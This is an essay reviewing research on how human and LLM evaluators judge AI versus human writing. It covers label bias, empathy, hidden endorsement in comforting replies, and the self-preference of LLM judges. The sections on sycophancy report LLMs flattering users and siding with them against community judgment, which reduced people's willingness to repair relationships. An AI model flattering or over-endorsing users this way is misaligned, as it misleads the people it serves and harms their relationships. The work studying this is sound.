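Readers who aren't told who or what wrote a text may guess, and their guesses can be wrong in a consistent direction. Porter and Machery (2024) studied this with poems by writers such as Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot, and imitations of them by ChatGPT-3.5. Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* reports that 1,634 participants each read five real poems and five imitations, and did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart.

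A separate group of 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty and rhythm. According to a press release from Nature Asia, people who didn't know who had written the poems rated the AI's more favorably. People who believed that an AI had written a poem rated it lower on 13 of the qualities, whoever had really written it.

Porter and Machery explain the two results together. Readers without much experience of poetry liked the AI's poems more because the poems were simpler and easier to understand. These readers also expected to prefer human poems, so they assumed that a person had written the poems they liked and that AI had written the human poems that confused them.

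Readers with no idea which poem was human would be right half the time, so doing worse than chance requires a misleading clue of this kind. Suppose readers like the AI's poem better in 60% of pairs. If they always assumed the better-liked poem was human, they would be right 40% of the time. If they used this rule in half the pairs and guessed at random in the rest, they would be right 45% of the time.

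But one group of readers guessed whether the poems were human-written and another group rated them, so the experiments don't show that the readers who liked a poem also thought a human wrote it. Perhaps simplicity affected both judgments separately. PsyPost's *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry* adds that the AI's poems imitated the same poets, which made them harder to identify than ordinary AI verse. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis also disputes that the poems were any good.

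The same mistake might explain why LLMs win blind comparisons of replies, since an evaluator who likes an LLM's reply might assume that a person wrote it and then like it even more. This would help LLMs overall only if evaluators took LLM replies for human more often than the real human ones. In Zhu and colleagues' unlabeled test, workers had to guess the source before choosing. They were right about half the time for rephrasing and persuasion, and 57% of the time for summaries, where their suspicions should have hurt the LLMs slightly.

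The results for summaries fit that prediction. Workers who saw labels chose the human summary 60.8% of the time when they thought it was human and 23.5% of the time when they thought it was the AI's. If workers without labels treated their own guesses as labels, they would choose the human summary 0.57 × 60.8% + 0.43 × 23.5% = 45% of the time, and they did. Had their guesses been no better than chance, the figure would have been 42%. In *When AI Gives Advice*, too, evaluators preferred the LLMs' replies despite more often suspecting that they were AI-written. Being mistaken for human writing may help AI poems, but evaluators can prefer LLMs' replies without making that mistake.

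### Is the AI penalty a bias?

Zhu and colleagues treat the effect of labels as a bias against AI, which is clearly right for some questions. For example, they asked workers which of two paragraphs was more readable. A label can't make a paragraph easier to read, so the 16-point change in their answers was a mistake.

For other questions, the source matters. A patient who can't check medical advice has to judge it partly by who gave it. The readers who trusted advice less when it was labeled as coming from AI were reasonable to consider the source, though they may have misjudged how reliable AI advice is.

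Empathy is the hardest case, because "How empathic is this reply?" can refer to the words or to the person behind them. *Why your brain doesn't trust robot hugs* (2026) summarizes the psychologist Anat Perry's argument that a person's empathy is valuable partly because it shows people where they stand in someone else's social world, which an AI's words cannot do.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a colleague cares about them. A colleague who cares would answer bad news warmly 90% of the time, and one who doesn't would do so 30% of the time. A warm reply raises the chance that the colleague cares to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. If the recipient then learns that a chatbot wrote the reply and would have written it for anyone, the chance goes back to 50%. The recipient has lost a reason to expect help later, even though the wording is the same.

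Merely suspecting that AI wrote a message can reduce its value. If the recipient thinks there is an even chance that the colleague had a chatbot write the reply, whether or not the colleague cares, a warm reply raises the chance that the colleague cares to only 59%. Wenger and colleagues describe an experiment with a similar pattern, in which participants rated supposedly human replies as less empathetic the more they believed that AI had edited them. But these suspicions were not randomly assigned, so a reply that already seemed cold may have made participants suspect AI.

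Perry's argument applies best to friends, relatives and colleagues. It is less clear why a label should matter when the human writer is a stranger on Prolific whom the recipient will never meet, and even less clear when the evaluator is a third party reading someone else's message. People may be applying a habit that makes sense among friends to a setting where it doesn't. If Perry is right, the penalty for an AI label should be much larger when the alternative is a reply from someone the recipient knows. The experiments described here mainly compare AI with strangers, so they can't test this.

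People's choices suggest that they value a human source for its own sake. Participants in Wenger and colleagues' studies usually chose a person's empathy over an AI's, despite rating the AI's replies higher. According to Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that participants rated identical replies higher when they believed a person had written them, and that some people would wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than get an AI's at once. People made these choices without having seen a reply, so the choices are hard to dismiss as misjudgments of the text.

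Readers may value human authors for the work they put into a story. In one of Raj, Berg and Seamans's experiments, readers thought less effort had gone into a story when they believed an AI had written it. Once the researchers adjusted for perceived effort, the AI label no longer lowered ratings. But the same readers rated both the effort and the story, so a general dislike of AI writing could have lowered both ratings.

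Readers may also care less about authorship than they say. BahamasB2B's *Who Wrote It Better?* had ChatGPT write a story in the style of the novelist Jason Brown and varied whether readers thought it was by an AI. People said they preferred human stories, but most invested as much time and money in reading the story when it was labeled as AI-written. This may not extend to replies to bad news, which, unlike stories, may matter to the recipient mainly because a particular person took the trouble to send them.

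## What can evaluators miss in a reply they prefer?

Evaluators can judge only what they notice, so they may prefer a reply that presents a guess about someone's motives as fact or recommends something that will not work. Researchers have studied such problems by comparing ratings with other evidence, such as trained readers' judgments or the results of trying an idea out.

### Comfort that confirms a guess

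In an invented example, someone writes, "My friend left my birthday party without saying goodbye. I think she's embarrassed by me." Two replies begin, "That must have hurt, especially on your birthday." One continues, "She clearly cares more about her image than about you." The other continues, "Could she have been ill, or upset about something else?"

Both replies open with the same words of comfort. The first then states the writer's guess as fact, although its author doesn't know why the friend left. If the guess is wrong, the reply could damage a good friendship.

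Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, measured how often an LLM does this. They had GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, answer 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post three times: once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other LLMs scored nearly 9,000 replies for nine behaviors, which formed three groups:

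- Soothing covers acknowledging feelings, calming the person and affirming their worth.
- Reframing covers suggesting another interpretation, explaining a psychological pattern and disagreeing with the person about who is to blame.
- Endorsing covers stating the person's guesses as fact, agreeing about who is to blame and raising the emotional temperature.

Soothing and endorsing were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.04), so readers can't tell from a comforting tone whether a reply also endorses the person's view. Each soothing behavior appeared in at least 80% of replies, while each endorsing behavior appeared in 19% to 40%.

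The friend and therapist instructions both made replies more soothing, by 0.35 and 0.48 standard deviations. But compared with replies written without instructions, the friend replies endorsed more (by 0.21) and reframed slightly less, while the therapist replies endorsed less (by 0.10) and reframed more. The friend replies were no more emotional than the therapist ones, but they more often stated posters' guesses as fact (by 13 percentage points) and agreed with posters' moral judgments (by 7 points).

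Chi and colleagues then tested whether ordinary readers notice the nine behaviors. They recruited 94 US adults through Prolific. Each read one post and its three replies, looked for the behaviors, and rated each reply's helpfulness from 0 to 4. Two raters with clinical training independently coded 60 of the same replies. Both trained raters found an endorsing behavior in 30 instances, and a majority of the lay raters found it in only 18 (60%). When both trained raters found no endorsement, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time.

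The lay raters also found the friend and therapist replies about equally helpful, with averages of 2.87 and 2.78. Evaluators in an ordinary blind comparison would probably notice less endorsement than these raters did, because they aren't told to look for it.

The 60% comes from only 30 instances, so the true figure could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Lay raters did little better at spotting reframing (67%), so endorsement may not be unusually hard to see. Trained raters also often disagreed with each other about endorsement, with a weighted kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing. The average lay rating agreed with the average trained rating about as well as trained raters agreed with each other (0.41). This doesn't make lay raters as good as trained ones, because averaging removes some of the noise in individual ratings. But the trained raters' disagreement does show that recognizing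 endorsement takes judgment even with training.

The similar helpfulness ratings are also weak evidence that readers don't care about endorsement. Across all the replies, the friend and therapist versions differed by only 0.31 standard deviations in endorsement. If one extra standard deviation of endorsement raised helpfulness by 0.3 points, the friend replies would score about 0.1 points higher. That is almost exactly the difference Chi and colleagues observed, and it was too small for their test to distinguish from zero.

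Endorsement can also be the right response. If the friend did leave because she was embarrassed, agreeing that she behaved badly may be kind and accurate. The risk comes from agreeing with more certainty than the facts support. Chi and colleagues did not measure how such replies affected the people who received them.

### Agreement and its effects

Researchers call an LLM sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters users too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 LLMs with people. When people answered general questions about personal problems, 39% of the replies that took a clear position endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do. The LLMs' average was 48 percentage points higher.

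The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. They chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the LLMs sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one example in which someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The top Reddit comment explained that visitors to such a park should take their trash home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

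The human rate for these posts is zero only because Cheng and colleagues selected posts with that rate. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) also object in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that Reddit users are unusually argumentative, which could make LLMs look more sycophantic than they would if compared with ordinary people. Cheng and colleagues report that their result holds when they use crowd workers' judgments instead.

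Maier and colleagues compared ChatGPT with human advisors more directly. Participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, and others with another participant, who received similar instructions. ChatGPT affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisors. So the gap doesn't depend on Reddit's culture. But keeping part of a lottery prize isn't wrong, so much of this agreement may have been reasonable.

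Cheng and colleagues measured the effects of agreement in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, people imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with approval, on seven-point scales.

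| Rating | First imagined conflict | Second imagined conflict | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an approving one. Yet people rated the approving replies higher and often described them as "objective" or "fair".

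In the second experiment, telling some participants that a person had written the reply raised their rating of its quality by 0.64 points but made no detectable difference to how much the approval affected their judgment.

These experiments had no neutral replies, so they can't separate the effect of approval from that of disapproval. Perhaps disapproval made people doubt themselves, and approval left their views as they were. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with a neutral one. One conversation with the sycophantic version did not make the test's 1,099 participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blame and perspective-taking are different outcomes from feeling in the right or wanting to apologize, but the result suggests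 disapproval may account for part of what Cheng and colleagues found.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who regularly talked with the sycophantic version felt more understood by it and better after each conversation than those who used the neutral one. But they did not feel more understood by other people, and they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). They spent about as much time with others as the neutral group did, so the change was in how they experienced their relationships.

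In a separate study, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to give as their reason that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to cite useful advice.

### Advice that people like but may not follow

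People can strongly prefer an advisor without being more influenced by its advice. In the donation experiment, participants rated ChatGPT's advice 0.89 standard deviations higher in quality than the human advice, which corresponds to a win rate of about 74% if ratings follow bell curves. Participants also found ChatGPT more trustworthy and more convincing.

Donations averaged £25.80 after a conversation with ChatGPT, £28.30 after one with a person and £30.40 with no advice, but all of these differences could be due to chance. The experiment was also too small to rule out an effect of advice. Compared with no advice, the results are compatible with ChatGPT lowering donations by as much as £10 or raising them by as much as £1.

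The two kinds of advice recommended similar amounts, so there was also little reason for them to have different effects. When ChatGPT recommended an amount, the average was £36.70, compared with £35.90 for the human advisors. ChatGPT's advice may have received higher ratings because of how it argued for that amount. ChatGPT wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisors, gave more facts about the charity and explained its recommendations more often.

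Participants were also told whether their advisor was an AI or a human, though about a third of those with a human advisor did not believe it. Participants still rated the quality of ChatGPT's advice higher when Maier and colleagues excluded those who did not believe their advisor was human.

### Errors that readers overlook

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers help each other. They used the free version, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found that 52% of its answers contained incorrect information and 77% were wordier than necessary.

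Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones and overlooked the incorrect information in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, sometimes when it was wrong, because it seemed thorough and well written. The human answers were strong competition, since the people who had asked the questions had accepted them as solutions.

If the answers in the comparison were wrong as often as the full set, about 20% of ChatGPT's answers (0.52 × 0.39) contained an error that a programmer missed. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 12 programmers, and it doesn't apply to current models, which are much better at programming.

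However, making fewer errors does not make the remaining ones easier to spot. Suppose a newer model is wrong in only 5% of its answers, but readers miss 80% of those errors because the errors are subtle and readers have learned to trust the model. Only 4% of its answers would then mislead a reader, a fifth of the earlier figure, but readers would catch a much smaller share of the errors.

Errors may also be easier to notice in a comparison than in ordinary use. When two answers contradict each other, the evaluator has a reason to check both, whereas a chatbot user usually sees only one answer.

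Some errors are impossible to catch either way, such as the LLM's invented criticism of Jenny's poem, which evaluators never saw.

### What people value and what they reward

People who miss errors may still care about accuracy. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky studied human-like tone using PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots. Before rating replies from up to four LLMs to the same prompt, PRISM participants rated the importance of several qualities in an AI's replies from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 89.6, factuality 88.7 and creativity 69.8.

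*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares the priorities that 1,396 participants stated in a survey with the 29,347 ratings they gave to replies. The researchers used a regression to estimate how strongly each of 12 features of a reply was associated with its rating, holding the others constant. Length had the strongest association, although the survey had not asked about it. A reply one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.6 points higher out of 100. The same difference in relevance to the prompt was associated with a 3.7-point increase, and in phrases expressing caution with almost no change, even though participants had rated the importance of safety at 80.5.

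These features explain only a small part of the variation in ratings among replies to the same prompt. Which LLM wrote a reply and where it appeared on the screen accounted for 19.5% of that variation, and adding all 12 features raised this to 25.6%.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who cared more about a quality gave more weight to the feature meant to represent it. On average, they found no detectable difference. But some of the features were poor measures, so this doesn't mean that people don't know what they want. For example, the researchers measured factuality by counting numbers and capitalized words, which had almost no relation to how factual participants found a reply.

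The researchers found a clear link when they used other participants' impressions instead of text features. For example, people who cared relatively more about factuality tended to give higher ratings to LLMs that others had found factual. Across the seven qualities, each standard deviation of extra importance raised the weight on the matching impression by an average of 0.93 points, compared with 0.08 for the text features.

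People's stated values therefore influence their ratings, but through impressions that can be mistaken. Participants judged longer replies to be more factual, so someone who sincerely values accuracy may end up rewarding length. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the longer replies were more accurate, though many probably contained more information.

People seem to have better insight into concrete preferences. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. All the LLMs in PRISM date from 2023, and the dataset has no human replies, so these results can't show which impressions lead evaluators to choose an LLM over a person.

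### Ideas that have to work

Some weaknesses in a proposal can't be seen until someone acts on it. Experts in an earlier study rated an LLM's research ideas higher than those of human researchers. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), from the same research group, tested whether the LLM's ideas led to better research.

Forty-three researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea about how to prompt LLMs. Of these ideas, 24 came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper on the results. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores, out of 10, for the proposals and the finished projects.

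| Score | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: project | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. Their final averages were also lower, but with only 43 projects these differences could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but much weaker evidence that they were worse than the human ideas.

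The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Those who read the proposals often assumed that the experiments would succeed. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they also noticed problems that the proposal reviewers had rarely mentioned, such as missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements.

Reviewers had also praised some AI proposals for plans that were too ambitious. One proposal was to recruit native speakers of several languages to judge an LLM's output, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an LLM as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced the planned human evaluation in six AI ideas and no human ones. But when Si and colleagues excluded those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell more than the human ideas' scores, so unrealistic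 plans explain only part of the drop.

The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so it doesn't show how good current models' research ideas are. It is relevant here mainly to advice. A detailed plan for confronting a boss may look better than "wait a week and see", but an evaluator can't see how the boss reacts. A rating of one reply also can't predict how a longer conversation will go, since ratings sometimes fall over many turns.

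### When the reader's reaction is what matters

Preferences are good evidence of how readers receive a reply, and sometimes that is the outcome that matters. A condolence message, for example, is mainly meant to comfort its reader. If the recipient finds one message more comforting than another, there may be no further test of quality to apply. The same is true of a thank-you note or a few words of encouragement before an exam.

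This defense works best when the recipient will not rely on anything in the reply. "I'm so sorry about your father" contains nothing to check or carry out. "Your father wouldn't have felt any pain" may be just as comforting, but it makes a claim about what happened that the recipient could later learn was false. A preference for the second message would measure its comfort but not its accuracy.

The evaluators must also react much as the recipient would. This condition is hard to meet in the many studies that use third-party evaluators, given how little recipients and outsiders agreed in the data from Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues. A recipient's own reaction is better evidence, but even that may be insufficient if the replies become a habit. People who used the sycophantic chatbot for three weeks felt better after each conversation, so their ratings accurately reflected how they felt at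 the time. But they couldn't have known from a single conversation that they would become slightly less satisfied with their social lives.

In Zhao and Hawkins's experiment on polite feedback, how well a preference measures success depends on the speaker's goal. If Ann only wants to make Bob feel good about his poem, a reply that readers find kind has probably mostly succeeded. If she wants to inform him, Bob also needs to accurately understand what she thought of it. Evaluators preferred the LLMs' replies most strongly when the goal was to inform, but some may have mistaken the LLMs' hedged praise for criticism.

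## How could an experiment separate the explanations, and can LLM judges help?

Zhao and Hawkins's evaluators chose between replies that differed in several ways at once. Compared with the human reply, the LLM's might make different points, use different words, run longer and show more effort. An experiment could vary these features one at a time. LLMs could help run it, but they judge writing too differently from people to replace human evaluators.

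### Crossing content with wording

The experiment would need real poems, so readers could check each reply against the poem it describes. Suppose 200 people each write a short poem and agree to receive feedback. An experienced reader gives each poem zero to three hearts. A crowd worker and an LLM then each write a reply based on the poem, its rating and one of Zhao and Hawkins's goals, such as being kind.

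An assistant turns each reply into a list of points, such as "good poem" and "last line doesn't fit". Other people and the LLM then turn every list back into a 14-word reply, without knowing who made the points. This gives four versions:

| | Human wording | LLM wording |
|---|---|---|
| Human's points | "It's a good poem, but I don't think the last line really fits it." | "This is a strong poem, although the final line feels somewhat out of place." |
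| LLM's points | "I really love the empty platform, but the last verse feels kind of rushed." | "The empty platform is a striking image, although the final verse feels somewhat rushed." |

Rewriting all four versions means any side effects affect them all. A fifth version keeps the LLM's wording and moves but removes the details, so that it could answer almost any poem: "There is some striking imagery here, although one or two lines feel somewhat rushed."

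A word such as "somewhat" is also a hedge, so the lists should record how firmly the writer makes each point. The rewriters can then keep the same degree of hedging.

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* made one of these comparisons, between human texts and LLM-improved versions of them. Raters still preferred the human original for a substantial portion and had no clear preference for many others. The paper did not test the reverse, an LLM's content in human wording.

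### Checking the rewrites

Making an LLM's text sound human is hard. *Small Is Enough* (2026) used small models to rewrite AI-edited paragraphs in a particular person's style. LLM judges then scored how AI-like the paragraphs seemed, from 0 to 10. The AI-edited paragraphs averaged 6.85, the rewrites 5.34 and real human paragraphs 3.47. The rewriting closed only about 45% of the gap between the AI-edited and human paragraphs, though this is a rough estimate because the judges disagreed.

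If rewriting leaves some of the LLM's style in place, the experiment could lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose wording explains the LLM's entire 66% win rate, a log-odds lead of 0.66. If the "human" version of its reply keeps 55% of the LLM's style, it will have a lead of 0.36 and win 59% of the time. A researcher who assumed the rewriting had worked would attribute that lead to the points the LLM made. Having people write the human versions should reduce this problem, and separate readers could test whether it did by guessing who worded each reply.

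The researchers should also check that the hedging stayed the same. They could use the test from *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how LLM rewriting changes the certainty of a text. Participants compared a human-written scientific finding with an LLM's version and marked which one stated the claim more confidently.

Rewriting can also damage a text. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried to create pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in how predictable their wording was. They made the wording less predictable by having the LLM choose less likely words, but some stories stopped making sense. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries. The researchers did not use the pairs because the stories failed a quality standard set in advance. The feedback experiment needs a similar standard, with independent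 readers rejecting any rewrite that is awkward or leaves out a point.

### What each explanation predicts

A second group of human writers would show how much effort matters. They would get 20 minutes per reply instead of two, and a bonus each time an evaluator chose their work. Their replies would go through the same process as the other replies and end up at the same length.

The table shows invented win rates against replies that make an ordinary crowd worker's points in human wording. In every row, the LLM's unedited reply wins 66% of the time.

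| Explanation | LLM's wording only | LLM's points only | Both | Both, without details | Motivated person's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Familiar or fluent wording | 66% | 50% | 66% | 66% | 50% |
| Moves, such as praise followed by criticism | 50% | 66% | 66% | 66% | 50% |
| Attention to the poem | 50% | 66% | 66% | 50% | 50% |
| Crowd workers' lack of effort | 50% | 66% | 66% | 50% | 66% |

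If length explains the preference, the LLM's advantage disappears once all replies have 14 words. The version without details separates the effect of the moves from the effect of attention, because it has the same moves but could come from someone who never read the poem. Removing the details also makes the reply less informative, so a separate group should rate how attentive each version seems. In the last two rows, the LLM does equally well, but people can match it by trying harder only in the last row.

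Real results would probably be mixed. If wording and points each won 58% alone and 66% together, each would contribute separately. If neither won more than 50% alone but they won 66% together, evaluators would be responding to the combination, which would fit Zhao and Hawkins's suggestion of higher-order social factors.

### What the poets understood

The recipients are the people who wrote the poems. Each reads one reply to their own poem and guesses how many hearts it received, then reads a second reply and chooses between the two. Third-party evaluators choose between the same pairs, so the researchers can compare the two groups' choices.

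Unlike preferences, the guesses can measure whether the feedback worked. Suppose that for three-heart poems, recipients guess 2.7 hearts on average after reading the human wording and 2.1 after the LLM's, yet 60% prefer the LLM's. Recipients would like the LLM's wording more but learn less from it. Zhao and Hawkins called for this kind of research into whether listeners can recover what the speaker really thinks.

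To test this concern, one group of replies should keep each source's usual hedging, because the main comparison holds hedging constant and so cannot measure its effect.

### What a mixed-effects regression adds

A regression can estimate the effects of points and wording together:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = cC + wW + iCW + evaluator + poem

P is the probability that an evaluator chooses a version over the ordinary human reply. C is 1 if the version makes the LLM's points and 0 if it makes the human's. W is 1 if it uses the LLM's wording and 0 if it uses the human's. If the LLM's points and wording each win 58% of the time alone and 66% together, *c* and *w* are both 0.32 and *i* is close to zero. If each wins only 50% alone but they still win 66% together, *c* and *w* are zero and *i* is 0.66.

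The last two terms are random effects, which allow for evaluators who lean towards one side whatever the poem and for poems on which one side happens to do better. Because the regression estimates how much both tendencies vary, its conclusions can extend to other evaluators and poems.

The regression should also let the effects of points and wording vary between evaluators. Suppose half the evaluators choose the LLM's wording 70% of the time and the other half choose it 30% of the time. The average is 50%, so *w* is zero, but the estimated variation between evaluators would be large.

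The experiment would need about 300 independent comparisons for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 58% win rate. It would need more if each evaluator judged several pairs, and many more to measure a small combined effect.

### Choices without preferences

Some evaluators may have no preference but must still choose a reply. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that such answers are common in the preference data used for RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trace the idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

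Their evidence comes partly from PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations. In 683 pairs of ratings, the same person rated nearly identical exchanges. The scores in 136 of these pairs (20%) were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One participant said "Hello" to a chatbot on three occasions, got the same friendly greeting each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, because they saw no plausible basis for a preference. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, someone gave ratings of 87 and 54 to the same neutral chatbot answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it could seem either balanced or evasive.

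The 57% covers only answers already found to be inconsistent, and it depends on the researchers' own judgment, so it doesn't estimate how many preferences are meaningless overall. PRISM participants also rated several chatbots' replies to the same prompt, so a greeting's score may have depended on the replies shown beside it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. But inconsistent answers don't always cancel out. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from a dataset on harmful requests, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests.

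Their remedies include repeating items in a later session, rewording them and swapping the order of replies. Three invented groups of evaluators show what repetition could reveal about a 66% win rate:

| Evaluators | LLM's win rate | Same choice when the pair is repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 66% always prefer the LLM's reply and 34% always prefer the human's | 66% | 100% |
| 32% always prefer the LLM's reply and 68% guess | 66% | 66% |
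| Everyone chooses the LLM's reply with a 66% probability each time | 66% | 55% |

In the second group, most people have no preference. The repeated pairs should be far apart, with the replies in the opposite order, so that people can't repeat their first choice just by remembering it or by always picking the reply on the left.

An "unsure" option would help too. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding an "I don't know" option can greatly change survey results. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues suggest letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, so a rater comparing two replies could mark both (*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, 2025). But some people would use either option to avoid a difficult decision. The experiment could offer "unsure" to a random half of the evaluators and require the rest to choose a reply, so that the Zhao and Hawkins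 results could be compared with those of the second group.

### Do LLM judges favor LLM writing?

An LLM judge could make thousands of comparisons cheaply, and Zhao and Hawkins suggest comparing LLMs' preferences with people's. The clearest problem is that LLM judges tend to favor text written by LLMs. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave LLMs pairs of descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by an LLM, and asked which item they would recommend. To check whether the LLMs' descriptions were simply better, the researchers had people choose between them without knowing who wrote which.

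The table shows how often each chose the item that GPT-4 had described:

| Text | LLM judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 89% | 36% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Film plot summaries | 70% | 58% |

People mostly chose the human-written product descriptions, so using LLM judges instead would have reversed the result. People and LLMs both favored GPT-4's paper abstracts, possibly because they were better, but the LLMs favored them more strongly. The human check was small, with 13 research assistants in total and six for each type of text. The LLM judges were models from 2023 and 2024.

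The people could say they had no preference, and in *AI AI Bias* (2024), an earlier version of the study, they did so in 118 of 1,064 comparisons, or 11%. Among the LLM judges, GPT-4 chose whichever film summary came first 73% of the time. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so this favored neither source. But choosing by position pulls a win rate towards 50%, as guessing does, so the LLM judges' real preference for LLM text may have been even stronger.

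*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found a similar pattern with résumés. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), LLMs preferred résumés they had written to human-written ones, even when the researchers controlled for content quality. The self-preference bias ranged from 68% to 88% across major models. This test is close to the wording half of the crossed experiment, and it suggests that an LLM judge might prefer LLM wording even where people don't.

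Labels affect LLM judges more than they affect people. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) compared passages by GPT-4 and the French writer Raymond Queneau in 30 literary styles. Evaluators chose the AI passage more often when its label falsely named a human author, and the effect was 2.5 times as large for LLM judges as for people. At a win rate near 50%, the label would change the rate by about 34 percentage points for LLM judges and 14 for people. LLM judges therefore can't replace people in labeled comparisons.

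### Does training make judges prefer familiar writing?

Preference training makes LLMs write more predictably, so it might also teach them to rate predictable writing higher. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Each copy wrote short stories and then judged pairs of stories from the other family. The researchers measured predictability by the probability of each token.

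Training made the stories more predictable, as expected. The trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than the untrained model's, and the trained Zephyr models' were 24% to 25% less surprising, as measured in each case by an LLM from the other family. But when the judges were asked which story was better, training did not raise any judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one by even one percentage point. For the pairs that differed most, the data don't rule out an increase of up to about 5 points.

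Training changed other behaviors more clearly. After training, the judges favored longer stories more when asked which story was more creative, and most could no longer tell a story from a copy with its words in random order. One Zephyr model chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. When asked instead which story was better, every judge chose the real one at least 88% of the time. Changing one word in the question can therefore make a judge useless, so researchers should first test judges on pairs with an obvious answer.

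This is weak evidence that larger judges don't prefer predictable writing, because the models had only seven billion parameters and the stories came from ten prompts. The study also can't show whether LLMs favor their own writing, because each judge read only the other family's stories.

### Discovering what judges reward

Most research on LLM judges tests for biases that someone already suspects. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) searched for new ones in 27,734 pairs of replies. They converted the replies into embeddings and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to represent each difference with a few of 32 features. GPT-5.1 described what set the replies apart in the five pairs where each feature was strongest. Another LLM tested each description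 on 100 new pairs, and 18 of the 32 passed.

The researchers then estimated how each feature changed a reply's chance of winning, holding length and the other features constant. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all favored concrete, measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, while people leaned the other way. The judges also preferred replies about emotions and empathy to replies about personal growth and resilience more strongly than people did. An LLM judge might therefore overestimate how much people like the concrete suggestions and expressions of sympathy common in LLM replies.

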